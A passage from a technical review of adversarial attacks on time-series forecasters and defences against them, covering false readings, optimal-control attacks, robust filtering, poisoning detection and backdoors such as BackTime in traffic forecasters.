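The top row of S moves the latest value back one place, and the bottom row computes the new forecast. Forecasting k steps ahead means multiplying the two readings by $S^k$. If $\delta$ holds the changes to the two readings, the k-step forecast changes by the bottom entry of $S^k\delta$. For example, the bottom row of $S^3$ is (0.21, −0.475), which gives the effects of Monday's and Tuesday's readings on Friday's forecast. A model of order d works the same way with a d × d matrix.

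Whether the effect fades depends on the eigenvalues of S, which are the solutions of

$$z^d = \theta_1 z^{d-1} + \theta_2 z^{d-2} + \dots + \theta_d$$

The entries of $S^k$ are built from the k-th powers of these solutions. In a stationary model every solution has a size below 1, so the powers shrink toward zero. Here both solutions are complex numbers of size 0.77, so the effect swings between positive and negative in a cycle of about five days. The swings shrink by 23 per cent a day, and by the tenth forecast the effect has fallen to 0.07. Course notes from Lancaster University describe the same damped cycle in the forecasts, which follow the same recurrence.

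For a model with a single weight, Lee (2018), in *Difference Equations*, distinguishes three cases. A shock dies out if the weight is between −1 and 1, lasts forever if the weight is exactly 1, and explodes if the weight is larger than 1. The same arithmetic applies to a false reading passed through recursive forecasts. The table gives the effect of raising the latest reading by 1:

| Weights | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
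|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.80 | 3.23 |
| 1.5 and −0.56 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The model in the bottom row is stationary, but it still magnifies the error for several steps before the error fades. So stationarity protects distant forecasts but not necessarily those for the next few hours.

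The damage also depends on how often the operators make a new forecast. In the demand forecaster with weights of 0.9 and −0.2, a 6 p.m. reading that is 100 megawatt-hours too high raises the forecasts for the next four hours by 90, 61, 37 and 21. If the operators forecast again at 7 p.m. with a true new reading, the false one now gets the weight of −0.2, so the new forecast for 8 p.m. is 20 too low instead of 61 too high. A forecast made at 8 p.m. no longer uses the false reading. An attacker gains most when someone commits to a plan based on a long forecast made just after the false reading, such as a schedule for the next day's generators.

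*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the exact worst case for a linear forecaster. Let M be the matrix that turns recent readings into forecasts. If the changes to the readings have a total size of 1, the largest possible total error in the forecasts is the largest singular value of M. In the example with Monday and Tuesday, this error is 0.92, which an attacker would cause by raising Monday's reading by 0.64 and lowering Tuesday's by 0.77.

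Anand and Pappas also show that the bound on this error can grow exponentially with the horizon if the part of the model that feeds forecasts back in is unstable. They tested this with simple linear forecasters of a noisy sine wave, and the error rose as the horizon grew. But the largest eigenvalue of the feedback in those forecasters was between 0.998 and 1.003, too close to 1 to produce exponential growth, and a longer horizon adds more errors to the total anyway.

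### Choosing the best false readings

An attacker usually wants a particular wrong forecast rather than the largest possible error. Let f be the forecasts without an attack, g the forecasts the attacker wants, and M the matrix of effects. The 2016 attack then comes down to

$$\min_{\delta} \ (f + M\delta - g)^{\top}\, W\, (f + M\delta - g)$$

where W says how much the attacker cares about each forecast. The forecasts are linear in $\delta$ and the loss squares them, so this is a quadratic programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. The training-time attack on the weights, by comparison, has to work its way downhill in small steps.

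The website hacker's budget requires each change to lie between 0 and $\beta$. The commodity trader's changes cannot be negative and can total at most $\beta$. For the paper mill owner, Alfeld and colleagues use a cost that grows with the square of the changes instead of a constraint, and a single formula then gives the best attack.

These limits can matter more than the optimisation. Suppose an attacker wants to lift Friday's forecast from −0.74 to 0 and can change each reading by up to 1. Raising Monday's reading and lowering Tuesday's brings the forecast to −0.055. If the attacker can only raise readings, like the hacker, raising Tuesday's would lower the forecast, and raising Monday's alone gets it no higher than −0.53.

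Some target forecasts are impossible to reach, however much the attacker changes the input values. With weights of 0.5 and −0.6, for example, no attacker can make the model forecast 1, 10 and 10, because once the first two forecasts are 1 and 10, the third must be 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 4.4. An attacker on a model of order d controls d input values, so the first d forecasts determine all the later ones. Alfeld and colleagues call the distance from the target to the nearest possible forecast the attacker's "disappointment".

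They measured the disappointment in a simulation with four random stationary models of order 5, a seven-day horizon and 1,000 random targets for each model. Its distribution was much the same for all four models, which they expected because no model should favour random targets. The average squared disappointment can also be calculated exactly. The possible forecasts fill five of the seven dimensions, and the targets are equally likely to point in any direction, so the average is 2 for every such model, out of an average squared target size of 7.

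The simulated attacker could change each of the five readings by at most a third of the standard deviation of the process's random shocks. Alfeld and colleagues compared the exact solution with two shortcuts. One tried 100 random attacks and kept the best, and the other adjusted one reading at a time, starting with the latest. The exact solution did clearly better than both shortcuts across another 1,000 random models, although its advantage was small for some of them. On real gas prices, the one-at-a-time shortcut did nearly as well as the exact solution when the limit on changes was loose or very tight.

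### Two attacks on a natural-gas forecast

In a more realistic case, the 2016 paper fitted a model of order 5 to US natural-gas prices from 2014 and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike by 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and the other wanted it to dip by 0.15 on those days. Both could only raise past prices, by a total of 0.1, which is less than the change either wanted on a single day.

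The attacker who wanted spikes got both. The attacker who wanted dips got the second but largely failed to get the first. The nearest possible forecast to the target included the first dip, so the model itself did not rule it out, but the attacker would have needed changes that the budget or the ban on lowering prices excluded. Raising prices could still produce a dip because a raised reading can lower later forecasts, as Tuesday's did.

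According to the text, the attackers cared most about the two days with spikes or dips, but the printed weights favour the first and tenth days, which is probably a misprint. If the code did use those weights, the second attacker had less reason to pursue a dip on the fifth day, and the failure would be less informative. The experiment used one model fitted to one stretch of prices, so it shows that such an attack can work on real data but not how often it would.

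### Pushing the process itself

Chen and Zhu's state attack pushes the process itself one step at a time. They treat it as a problem in optimal control, the mathematics used to steer rockets and run chemical plants. Such a problem has a state, a cost and a policy.

The state is everything about the present that matters for the future. In an autoregressive process that means the last p values, which Chen and Zhu collect in a vector $s_t$ along with a 1 for the constant term. If the attacker's push is $u_t$ and the natural random shock is $w_t$, the state moves according to

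$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B(u_t + w_t)$$

The matrix A contains the true weights of the process. The forecaster uses a second matrix of estimated weights, which can differ from A.

The cost adds up how far the forecasts miss the attacker's targets and how hard the attacker pushes. For an attacker who cares only about each day's forecast of the next day, it is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \left(\hat{x}_{t+1|t} - g_{t+1}\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} u_t^2\ \right]$$

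where $\hat{x}_{t+1|t}$ is the forecast made at time t, $g_{t+1}$ is the target for it, and $\lambda$ is the price of effort. Other versions of the cost cover an attacker who cares only about forecasts of the final day, or about every forecast made at any time.

A policy is a rule that gives the push for each possible state. The attacker needs one instead of a fixed list of pushes because random shocks keep changing the state. Chen and Zhu work out the best policy backward from the end. The last push comes too late to affect any forecast that counts, so it is zero. For the push before it, the attacker weighs the effort of pushing against the effect on one remaining forecast, for the push before that, on two, and so on. At every stage the lowest achievable remaining cost is a quadratic function of the state, which makes the best push a constant plus a weighted sum of the recent values. Control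 engineers call this solution the linear quadratic regulator. The random shocks add to the expected cost but do not change the policy, so the attacker does not need to know how large they are.

In one of Chen and Zhu's examples, the process follows $x_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5x_t$ plus a shock, so it settles around 2. The forecaster predicts $0.9 + 0.6x_t$, and the attacker wants every forecast to equal 1. This happens when $x_t$ is about 0.17, which is 1.83 below normal. Holding the process there takes a push of −0.92 at every step, half the full distance, because half of the previous step's displacement carries over. An attacker who falsified the readings instead would have to misreport by the full 1.83 each time. If the attacker's objective also penalizes effort, the best attack stops somewhat short of the target.

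An attack of this kind can succeed without making the forecasts inaccurate. If a factory owner really cuts demand, a forecast of lower demand may be correct. The harm comes from what people do with the forecast, or from the factory returning to normal after they have acted on it.

### Planned and greedy attacks

To find out what planning is worth, Chen and Zhu compared the optimal policy with a greedy one. At each step, the greedy attacker picks the push that gives the best result for the very next forecast, net of effort, and ignores everything after that. The process in this experiment swings up and down with weights of 0.4, −0.3 and −0.7, and the forecaster's weights are close to the true ones, at 0.41, −0.29 and −0.68. The process starts at 10, and the attacker wants forecasts that swing half as widely. Over 50 runs of 15 steps, the average costs were:

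| Attack | Mean cost |
|---|---|
| None | 133.9 |
| Planned | 11.5 |
| Greedy | 1,492 |

The planned attack cut the attacker's loss by 91 per cent, while the greedy attack left the attacker 11 times worse off than doing nothing. This is because of the forecaster's weights. A push of 1 moves the next forecast by only 0.41, so correcting a forecast takes a push more than twice as large as the correction. The same push has a weight of −0.29 one step later and −0.68 a step after that. Each correction therefore creates a larger error soon afterwards, and the greedy attacker responds with a larger push. The published coefficients imply that the values grow by about 20 per cent a step under the greedy rule, compared with less than 2 per cent without an attack.

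In control engineering, such a system is said to have an unstable zero, meaning that its internal values can grow without limit while the controlled output stays small. Here that property makes the short-sighted attacker fail, but Anand and Pappas point out that it can also help a patient one, who could drive a forecaster's internal state to extreme values while a detector that monitors the output registers almost nothing.

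The greedy attack did much better in Chen and Zhu's second comparison, which used a published model of quarterly growth in US gross national product (GNP) from 1947 to 1991. The attacker wanted every forecast of growth in the final quarter to be 1 per cent. The attacker's average loss, in ten-thousandths, was 6.87 with no attack, 3.03 with planning and 3.23 with the greedy rule. Planning was reliably better, but only by about 6 per cent. The forecaster's weights are both positive (0.33 and 0.13), so an old push still acts in the same direction as a new one and no runaway correction occurs. The greedy attack's failure in the first experiment therefore came from combining the greedy rule with a particular kind of forecaster.

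The GNP attack also shows how well a stable forecaster resists a distant target. Five quarters ahead, its prediction is close to its long-run level of about 0.76 per cent, almost regardless of the latest figure. In the run that Chen and Zhu plot, the planned attack at one point pushed quarterly growth by 5.9 percentage points, more than four times the standard deviation of the largest shocks in the model. This raised the forecast for the final quarter to 0.84 per cent. The greedy attack pushed growth by 7.2 points and raised the forecast to 0.79 per cent. Nobody could secretly add 6 per cent to a country's output in three months, but the model allows it because the experiment penalised effort very lightly.

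Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in simulated driving in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*. A Kalman filter keeps a running estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead, and corrects it with each new measurement. Old measurements therefore still influence the present estimate, so an attacker who starts early can spread the changes out. In their simulations, the planned attack usually needed far less manipulation than the greedy one and disturbed the system's earlier output much less. However, their greedy attacker made the largest permitted change at every step, so the gap partly reflects how crude that attack was. Both studies come from the same research group, and neither tested a system in real use.

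### What the attacker has to know

All the planned attacks so far assume that the attacker knows both the process and the forecaster. For a linear forecaster this assumption is weaker than it looks. In the example with Monday and Tuesday, an outsider who sees the forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74, and knows that Tuesday's reading was 2 and that the model has order 2, can write down two equations:

$$-1 = 0.4\,\theta_1 + 2\,\theta_2, \qquad -0.74 = -1\,\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2$$

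The only solution is 0.5 and −0.6. A forecaster who publishes a recursive forecast for several days ahead therefore comes close to revealing the model. Rounding the forecasts would make the solution less precise, but more forecasts would make it more precise again.

The process itself is harder to learn. Chen and Zhu tested an attacker who starts with no knowledge of either a nonlinear process or its forecaster. The attacker only watches for the first 17 of 50 steps. At each later step, the attacker fits linear models of order 3 to the 15 most recent examples, plans five steps ahead and makes only the first push in the plan. The average cost over 100 runs was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who knew everything and began at the same time. Most of the visible difference came in the first few steps of the attack, when the forecasts jumped around before settling near the target.

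Not knowing the system roughly tripled the attacker's cost but didn't stop the attack. But this system was easy to learn because it has a single variable that depends only on its previous value. Hourly demand also depends on the weather, the time of day and the season, and an attacker would learn very little about it from 15 observations. An operator might also notice the attack's erratic start.

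Anand and Pappas describe a shortcut that requires no learning and no access to the model. Because a good forecaster's predictions resemble what later happens, an attacker can use past data to estimate how the size of the output relates to the size of the input, then scale the readings as much as possible without triggering a simple alarm. But the formula includes the true future values, which are what the forecaster is meant to predict, so a real attacker would need a decent forecast of their own.

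### If the forecaster is not linear

With a linear forecaster, an attacker can compute the effect of each false reading once and reuse the result at any time. In a nonlinear model, the effect depends on the other readings, so the matrix M describes only the effect of small changes around the current input, and solving the quadratic programme no longer guarantees the best attack. Chen and Zhu approximate a nonlinear process with a linear one, solve for the best attack, and repeat the approximation around the improved solution. This generally works well but is not provably optimal. Attackers usually use the gradients of neural forecasters in a similar way, and only experiments can show how well that works.

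The analysis separately assumes that the forecaster is recursive, meaning that it uses each forecast as an input to the next. Some forecasters instead fit a separate set of weights for each future hour and never feed a forecast back in. The quadratic programme would still apply to them, with a different matrix M, if each set of weights defines a linear model. But errors would not compound from one forecast to the next, and the eigenvalues of S would no longer determine how fast the errors fade.

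### If the forecaster responds

The attacks of 2016 and 2019 also assume that the victim does nothing. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017) let the forecaster verify one day's reading independently, so that the attacker can't change it. The forecaster announces the day in advance, and the attacker plans around it.

Suppose a model forecasts Friday and Saturday from Wednesday and Thursday, with weights of 1.5 on the previous day and −1 on the day before that. If the attacker's changes have a total size of 1, the worst squared error is 6.9 when the forecaster verifies neither day, 3.8 when the forecaster verifies Wednesday and 3.25 when the forecaster verifies Thursday. For models of order 5 fitted to prices in ten futures markets, verifying the best day reduced the worst-case loss by between 78 and 97 per cent. Because the loss is squared error,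 the errors themselves shrank by about 53 to 83 per cent, which is still a large reduction for checking one value in five.

The best day to check depends on the model. In all ten markets it was the latest day, which also had the largest weight. Among 10,000 random stationary models, however, the latest day was best in only 49 per cent and the day with the largest weight in 55 per cent. In 24 per cent, neither was best. A forecaster can find the best day by computing the worst case for each one, which takes almost no time for a linear model.

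Verification works against false readings but not against Chen and Zhu's attacker, whose readings are all true. The defender would instead have to notice that the process is behaving strangely. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) studies this kind of detection when an attacker replaces a controller's commands to a physical system. The controller tests its measurements for signs of the change and can presumably switch to a safer mode if it finds them. Chen and Zhu's cost function penalizes effort by the attacker but not detection, so their figures describe an attack on an operator who never checks for strange behavior.

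## Theory: what can still be recovered or detected

The dependence that spreads a false value through the training data also makes that value easier to recognise. In the AR(1) series with a weight of 0.8 and a variance of 1, a reading of 3 is three standard deviations from the mean, and a reading at least that far out occurs by chance about once in 370. But if the readings on either side are both 0, the value between them has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of only 0.47, so a reading of 3 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. A defender who compares each reading with its neighbours can therefore catch much smaller errors than one who only checks the range.

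### Cleaning a series one reading at a time

A robust filter makes this comparison as the data arrive. Stockinger and Dutter, in *Robust Time Series Analysis*, a survey of the early statistical work, describe a simple version for autoregressive models. The filter predicts the next reading from the last few cleaned values and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading to get the surprise. It then limits the surprise and adds what remains to the prediction. The result is the new cleaned value, which the next prediction uses in place of the raw reading:

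$$\hat{x}_t = p_t + s\,\psi\!\left(\frac{y_t - p_t}{s}\right)$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading, $p_t$ is the prediction, and $s$ is the typical size of a surprise. The function $\psi$ leaves small surprises unchanged. Some versions of $\psi$ cap large surprises, and others set them to zero, so that the prediction replaces the reading.

Suppose the cleaned value at 5 p.m. is 1, the weight is 0.8 and s is 0.6. The filter predicts 0.8 for 6 p.m. If a false reading of 10 arrives, the surprise is 9.2, about 15 times the normal size, so the filter keeps 0.8 instead. It then predicts 0.64 for 7 p.m., and a true reading of 0.5 is close enough to be accepted. Without the cleaning step, the filter would have predicted 8 for 7 p.m., and the true reading of 0.5 would have looked wrong.

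This also protects the training table. If the engineer builds the table from the cleaned series, the replacement appears in every row that would have contained the false reading.

A filter that rejects large surprises can lose track of the process. Suppose the weight is 1, so that changes are permanent, and true demand jumps by 10. A filter that rejects any surprise above 1.8 (three times 0.6) will reject the jump, keep predicting the old level, and reject the next reading too. Stockinger and Dutter warn that such a filter may never recover. A better version increases s after each rejection, because a prediction based on older information is less certain. It would accept the new level after about 30 readings. A filter that caps surprises at 1.8 instead of rejecting them would catch up in six readings, but it would follow a sustained false level just as quickly.

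The filter needs the model's weights, which the engineer is still trying to estimate from the contaminated record. The usual solution is to start with rough weights from a robust regression, then alternate between cleaning the series and refitting the weights by least squares until the weights settle. In simulations that Stockinger and Dutter report, this gave less biased weights than generalised M-estimators when the outliers were false readings. It did badly when the outliers were real shocks, because smoothing those away discards some of the best data.

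It therefore helps to know which kind of outlier is present. The survey suggests plotting each residual (the gap between a reading and the fitted model's prediction) against the next one. A false reading of 10 among values near zero produces a residual of about 10 followed by one of about −8, while a real shock produces one large residual followed by an ordinary one.

### Tracking a process through false readings

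Engineers have long used such filters, but Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021), in *Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions*, knew of only one earlier work with a rigorous guarantee against outliers. That guarantee required the designer to know the distribution of the bad readings and held only as their share shrank toward zero. Chen and colleagues' guarantee holds for any fixed share of bad readings below one half.

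The defender in their model knows the weights of a linear process and wants to estimate its true path. At each step, the attacker gains control of the reading with probability $\eta$. The attacker can then replace it with any value and coordinate the false values over time, but cannot choose which readings to control. Chen, Koehler and colleagues compare their method with an ideal one that knows which readings are false. The extra loss per step is at most roughly proportional to

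$$\eta \log(1/\eta)\left(m + d\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\,\log\log T\right)$$

where m is the number of measurements per step, d the number of variables in the process, $\sigma^2$ the variance of its shocks, $\tau^2$ the variance of ordinary measurement noise, and T the length of the record. The length hardly matters, since log log T rises only from 2.2 to 2.6 between one year of hourly data and a hundred. This bound is for a finished record. For live data they prove a somewhat weaker one.

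If the process is strictly stable, a much simpler method works. The defender predicts from only the last few readings and replaces any implausibly large prediction with zero, the long-run mean. This method fails for a random walk, where the weight is 1. After T steps, a random walk is typically about $\sqrt{T}$ from its start, so any fixed limit high enough to allow the true values also allows very large false ones.

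Recovery requires that the attacker cannot choose when the corruptions occur. Chen, Koehler and colleagues describe an attacker who picks a stretch at the end of a random walk, invents a second walk from the same starting point, and replaces a random half of the readings with values from it. The defender sees two equally plausible paths, each with half the readings, and no method can tell which is real. In a stationary series the same attack would do limited damage, because both paths stay near the mean.

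### Recovering the weights after repeated shocks

A defender who already knows the weights can use these results to protect live inputs. Learning the weights from an attacked record is a separate problem, and the strongest theorems about it cover the case where shocks disturb the process itself and every reading is accurate.

Yalcin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Recovery for System Identification With More Corrupt Data Than Clean Data*, let the attacker add shocks of any finite size, which may depend on one another. Between attacks there is no noise at all, so the process follows its rule exactly. For a single variable, their method picks the weight a that minimises the sum of the absolute errors rather than their squares:

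$$\min_a \sum_t |x_{t+1} - a\,x_t|$$

Each step suggests its own estimate of the weight, the ratio of the new value to the old one. The solution is a weighted median of these ratios, in which each step counts in proportion to the size of the old value. At every step without an attack the ratio is exactly right, so the method recovers the true weight whenever those steps carry more than half the total. Suppose the true weight is 0.8 and the attacker subtracts 5 at the second step:

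| Old value | New value | Ratio | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | none |
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.175 | −5 |
| 1.4 | 1.12 | 0.8 | none |

The clean steps count for 11.4 and the attacked step for 8, so the estimate is exactly 0.8. Least squares gives 0.56.

The same thing happens if the attacker strikes at every second step, whatever the size of the shocks. Each attacked step starts from a value that has just shrunk by a fifth, so it counts for less than the clean step before it. If the weight were above 1, the values would grow between attacks and this argument would fail. For a process with n variables, the corresponding theorem requires at least n clean steps between attacks, along with conditions on the dynamics. The title's claim of recovery from "more corrupt data than clean data" comes from a separate result about attacks at random times.

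As Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, point out, earlier results for random attack times assumed that the shocks average zero. That excludes an attacker who always pushes demand upward. They prove that the absolute-error method still recovers the exact weights if attacks occur with a probability p below one half, even if every shock has the same sign. Leaving aside logarithms and a factor for the shape of the shocks, a sufficient record length is proportional to

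$$\frac{d}{p\,(1-2p)^2\,(1-\lVert A\rVert)^2}$$

where $\lVert A\rVert$, which must be below 1, is the most the process can magnify any state in one step. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.95 makes the bound 64 times larger. The bound is lowest when one step in six is attacked, because a process that never moves reveals nothing about its weights. It is 44 times higher at 47 per cent and 378 times higher at 49 per cent. In a simulation with $\lVert A\rVert$ at 0.95 and huge, almost always positive shocks, the method recovered the weights with 47 per cent of the steps attacked and failed at 50 per cent.

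An attacker who can act at every step defeats any method. Kim and Lavaei give the example of a process with a positive weight below 1 that starts between 0 and 1. If the attacker subtracts 1 whenever the value is positive and adds 1 whenever it is negative, the values alternate in sign forever. If the true weight is 0.8, the estimated weight ends up near −1.

Real demand also has ordinary noise, which makes exact recovery impossible even without an attacker. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) deals with noise and attacks together. It uses a threshold to discard suspect data and assumes that at least half the time steps are clean. The threshold can also discard clean data, so the noise in the remaining data may no longer average zero, and the proof has to account for this.

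Two papers from 2025 make different assumptions about what the defender observes. Kim and Lavaei (2025), in *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks*, consider a defender who sees only some outputs of the process. The tolerable attack probability then falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the order of the model the defender wants to recover. *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) assumes that the defender has many separate runs of the same system and that the attacker can rewrite a share $\eta$ of them entirely. The error then includes a term proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$ that more data cannot remove. The assumption of many runs could suit a machine that engineers restart hundreds of times, but not a region's demand history, which is a single run.

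### Why false records are harder than real shocks

The absolute-error method is much less reliable when the attacker falsifies the record. Suppose the true series is 10, 8, 6.4, 5.12 and 4.1, and the attacker changes the 6.4 to 100. The step from the false reading to the next value has a ratio of 5.12/100, or about 0.05, and a weight of 100. The other steps have a combined weight of about 23, so the estimate is about 0.05. If a real shock had raised the process to 100, the next value would have been 80, and that step would have given the correct ratio of 0.8.

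In the equations, one false reading is equivalent to a shock followed immediately by another that cancels its effect. The random-attack theorem does not cover this case because it requires every step to have the same chance of being clean, whatever came before. The method is also an M-estimator, the kind that Martin considered hopeless against additive outliers.

Tran and Ward (2016), in *Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data*, study false measurements, such as those from a recorder that fails for unknown periods. They prove that a method can, with high probability, recover both the exact equations of certain chaotic systems and the errors, provided that the equations are polynomials and only a limited share of the measurements are false.

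### Looking for poison in the residuals

A defender may only need to know that someone has altered the record. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) studies an attacker who edits a finished record before an engineer fits a linear model to it by least squares. The engineer can test whether the residuals are larger than the known level of natural noise would explain, and whether each residual is correlated with the next. Both tests should reveal careless tampering. Russo proves that changes unrelated to the noise cannot reduce the expected sum of squared residuals, and they usually increase it.

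Suppose someone adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every reading of the AR(1) series. The fitted weight drops only from 0.80 to 0.77, but the variance of the residuals rises by 18 per cent. In a record of 500 readings, chance would typically change that variance by about 6 per cent, so a defender who knows the normal residual variance has a good chance of noticing the rise. The correlation between neighbouring residuals would be about −0.04, which would be detectable in a year of hourly data but not in 500 readings.

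To see how an attack can avoid these tests, let $\Delta x_t$ be the change to the reading at time t. Measured against the true weights, the natural shock $w_t$ now appears to be

$$\tilde{w}_t = w_t + \Delta x_{t+1} - A\,\Delta x_t$$

If the changes follow the dynamics of the process, the last two terms cancel. False additions of 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on create only one extra surprise, at the start, and it is small enough to look like a natural shock. But these changes barely affect the fitted weights, because they follow the true rule. They would be more useful for distorting a live forecast.

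An attacker who wants to change the weights has to break the rule somewhere, but one who knows the data can hide this by reducing some residuals while increasing others. Russo's stealthy attack searches for the changes that move the weights furthest while keeping several quantities close to their original values: the size of the readings, the sum of squared residuals, and the correlations between residuals up to 25 steps apart. Russo tested it on a simulated system with four variables and 500 time steps. With a tolerance of 5 per cent on every quantity, the average error in the weights was large enough to put the next prediction off by about 2 for some states of size 1, and the residual tests detected nothing unusual.

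That figure might overstate the practical harm. The wrong weights still fit the poisoned record well, so they are probably most wrong for combinations of values that rarely occur in it. A forecaster might lose little accuracy under familiar conditions, but a controller that moved the system into unfamiliar states could make serious mistakes. The attacker also needs the full record and knowledge of the tests, and Russo ran the attack on one system with ten random seeds.

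Some attacks need a different test. In another of Russo's examples, the attacker replaces the record of a control input with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. The replacement looks normal by itself but is unrelated to what the system did, so the estimated effect of the input falls from 0.5 toward zero. A standard F-test, which measures how much the input helps to explain the output, detects the replacement. With 1,000 readings, the statistic was 233 for the true record and 0.15 for the false one.

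### Paying for independent evidence

When false readings imitate the dynamics, more analysis of the same data may not help, and the defender needs evidence from elsewhere. In the 2017 defence, the forecaster gets this evidence by verifying one day's reading. The forecaster also does not have to guess the attacker's aim, because Alfeld and colleagues prove that preparing for every possible target is equivalent to preparing for a single attacker who wants the largest possible error.

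A forecaster can use the same calculation to compare other defences, such as switching to a model that is harder to manipulate. In the two-day example, the worst squared error without any defence was 6.9. Against an AR(1) model with a weight of 0.8, the same attacker could cause a squared error of at most 1.05. That model might forecast less accurately on unpoisoned data, so the forecaster would have to weigh the lost accuracy against the protection.

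### What carries over to neural forecasters

None of these guarantees applies to an ordinary neural forecaster. The Kalman result holds only for a known linear process. Kim and Lavaei expect their 2024 theorem to extend to nonlinear processes that are weighted sums of known functions, but a neural network learns its functions from the data. The 2017 framework allows any predictor in principle, but Alfeld and colleagues could compute the best defence only for linear predictors and left nonlinear ones to future work.

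Neural networks have residuals too, but Russo's thresholds assume a linear least-squares fit and normally distributed noise. A flexible network can also fit the poisoned data. If it has learned to forecast a backdoor's target pattern after the trigger, its errors on the poisoned windows will be small, so a residual test could miss those windows.

Robust filtering is easier to transfer because it relies on dependence in the data, regardless of which model is trained later. An engineer can clean a demand record with an autoregressive filter and then train a neural network on the result. This should remove isolated false readings, but a gradual false pattern can get through. In the AR(1) example, the natural shocks have a standard deviation of 0.6. An attacker who adds a surprise of that size at each step can raise the false readings to almost 3 without creating a large surprise at any step.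 An attacker could shape a backdoor's trigger and target pattern this way.

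## Experiments on poisoned forecasters

The guarantees for linear models do not cover neural forecasters, so researchers have had to measure the effects of poisoning on them by experiment. Most of these experiments concern backdoors, and most report two errors, both of which an attacker wants to be low. The clean error is the average gap between the forecasts and the actual values when the inputs are untouched. The triggered error is the average gap between the forecasts and the attacker's target when the inputs contain the trigger.

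### Planting a backdoor in a record

A forecaster is trained to predict the part of the series that follows each window, so a backdoor attacker, unlike the attacker in BadNets, has no separate labels to change. For example, an attacker who can edit an archive of demand data could write a trigger into the hours from 2 to 5 p.m. and a target pattern into the hours that follow. Cutting the archive into windows then produces the poisoned training examples.

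Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, published the first attack of this kind on forecasters with several channels. Their models read 12 steps and forecast the next 12. The trigger takes up four steps and the target pattern the next seven. To make both, the attacker repeats the last true reading before the trigger and adds positive or negative offsets. These are at most 0.2 standard deviations in size for the trigger and 0.4 for the pattern.

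These 11 false values overlap 34 windows, but only seven windows have the whole trigger in their history and at least some of the pattern in their future, and only one of those has the whole pattern there. When Lin and colleagues optimise the trigger, they therefore ignore windows without the whole trigger and weight the others by how much of the pattern is in their future.

To decide where to put the shapes, the researchers trained a model on clean traffic data and sorted the timestamps into ten groups by the size of its forecast errors. They then poisoned one group at a time with the same weak trigger. The attack had the most effect where the clean model had done worst, so their attack, BackTime, uses the 3 per cent of timestamps with the largest clean errors. However, they measured the effect by how much closer the poisoned model's forecasts came to the target than the clean model's. Where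 the clean model forecasts badly, it may start farther from the target and leave more room for improvement, so these timestamps may not be as unusually vulnerable as they look.

A small neural network generates a separate trigger for each chosen timestamp. It compares the slow movements of the attacked channels, such as trends and daily cycles, because a trigger that works on one road sensor will probably work on a similar one. It combines this comparison with the six readings before the trigger to produce the four trigger values. In early trials the network kept making the triggers larger, probably because forecasters learn large deviations more easily, so Lin and colleagues built the height limit into its output. They also penalised triggers whose values do not sum to about zero, so that the false readings go up and down like ordinary noise.

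Like the attack on autoregressive weights, the training has two levels, because the best trigger and the trained forecaster depend on each other. The attacker cannot see the victim's model, so Lin and colleagues use a substitute. They train the substitute on the poisoned record for a while, adjust the trigger network to bring the substitute's forecasts closer to the target, and repeat. The victim then trains a different model on the final poisoned record.

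To use the backdoor in live operation, the attacker has to choose the false readings before the true ones arrive, so the trigger network can use only readings from before the trigger starts. The attacker therefore cannot match the false readings to the true ones they replace, and can only keep them close to recent readings.

### What BackTime achieved

The table shows the results for 358 road sensors in California, measured in vehicles per five minutes. The random trigger is a fixed, meaningless shape that Lin and colleagues inserted at random timestamps for comparison.

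| Forecaster | Clean error, no attack | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from target, no attack | Triggered error, random trigger | Triggered error, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | 20.00 | 21.23 | 28.63 | 29.30 | 20.83 |
| FEDformer | 15.78 | 16.34 | 39.86 | 15.70 | 14.05 |
| Autoformer | 16.03 | 17.12 | 38.38 | 20.98 | 17.68 |
| Average | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |

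On average, BackTime halved the distance from the target and raised the clean error by 6 per cent. FEDformer was also the substitute model, so the other two rows are a better test of the attack when the attacker does not know the victim's model.

The random trigger achieved three quarters of BackTime's average effect. It worked almost as well as BackTime on FEDformer but did not work at all on TimesNet. On a second set of traffic data, it beat BackTime on FEDformer by 16.67 to 25.92. So for some forecasters, repeating any shape before the target pattern is enough, and the trigger network is useful only for others.

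A comparison with a naive forecast is missing. The target pattern stays within 0.4 standard deviations of the last reading before the trigger, so a model that just repeated that reading would also come fairly close to the target.

Across five datasets, the average reduction in distance from the target ranged from 44 to 84 per cent. The largest reduction was on weather data, where the distance fell from 94.43 to 15.49. But the clean error also fell, from 12.75 to 8.43, and there is no obvious reason why poisoning should make a forecaster a third more accurate. The results for this dataset probably vary a lot between training runs.

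The poisoning rate of 3 per cent also understates how much of the data is false, because it counts only the chosen timestamps. Each timestamp involves 11 false values in each attacked channel, so up to a third of the values in those channels are false. Lin and colleagues attack 30 per cent of the channels, so up to 10 per cent of all readings are false. In the traffic data, the attacker would have to control about 107 sensors, first in the archive and then again in live operation. The attack still worked with half as many timestamps.

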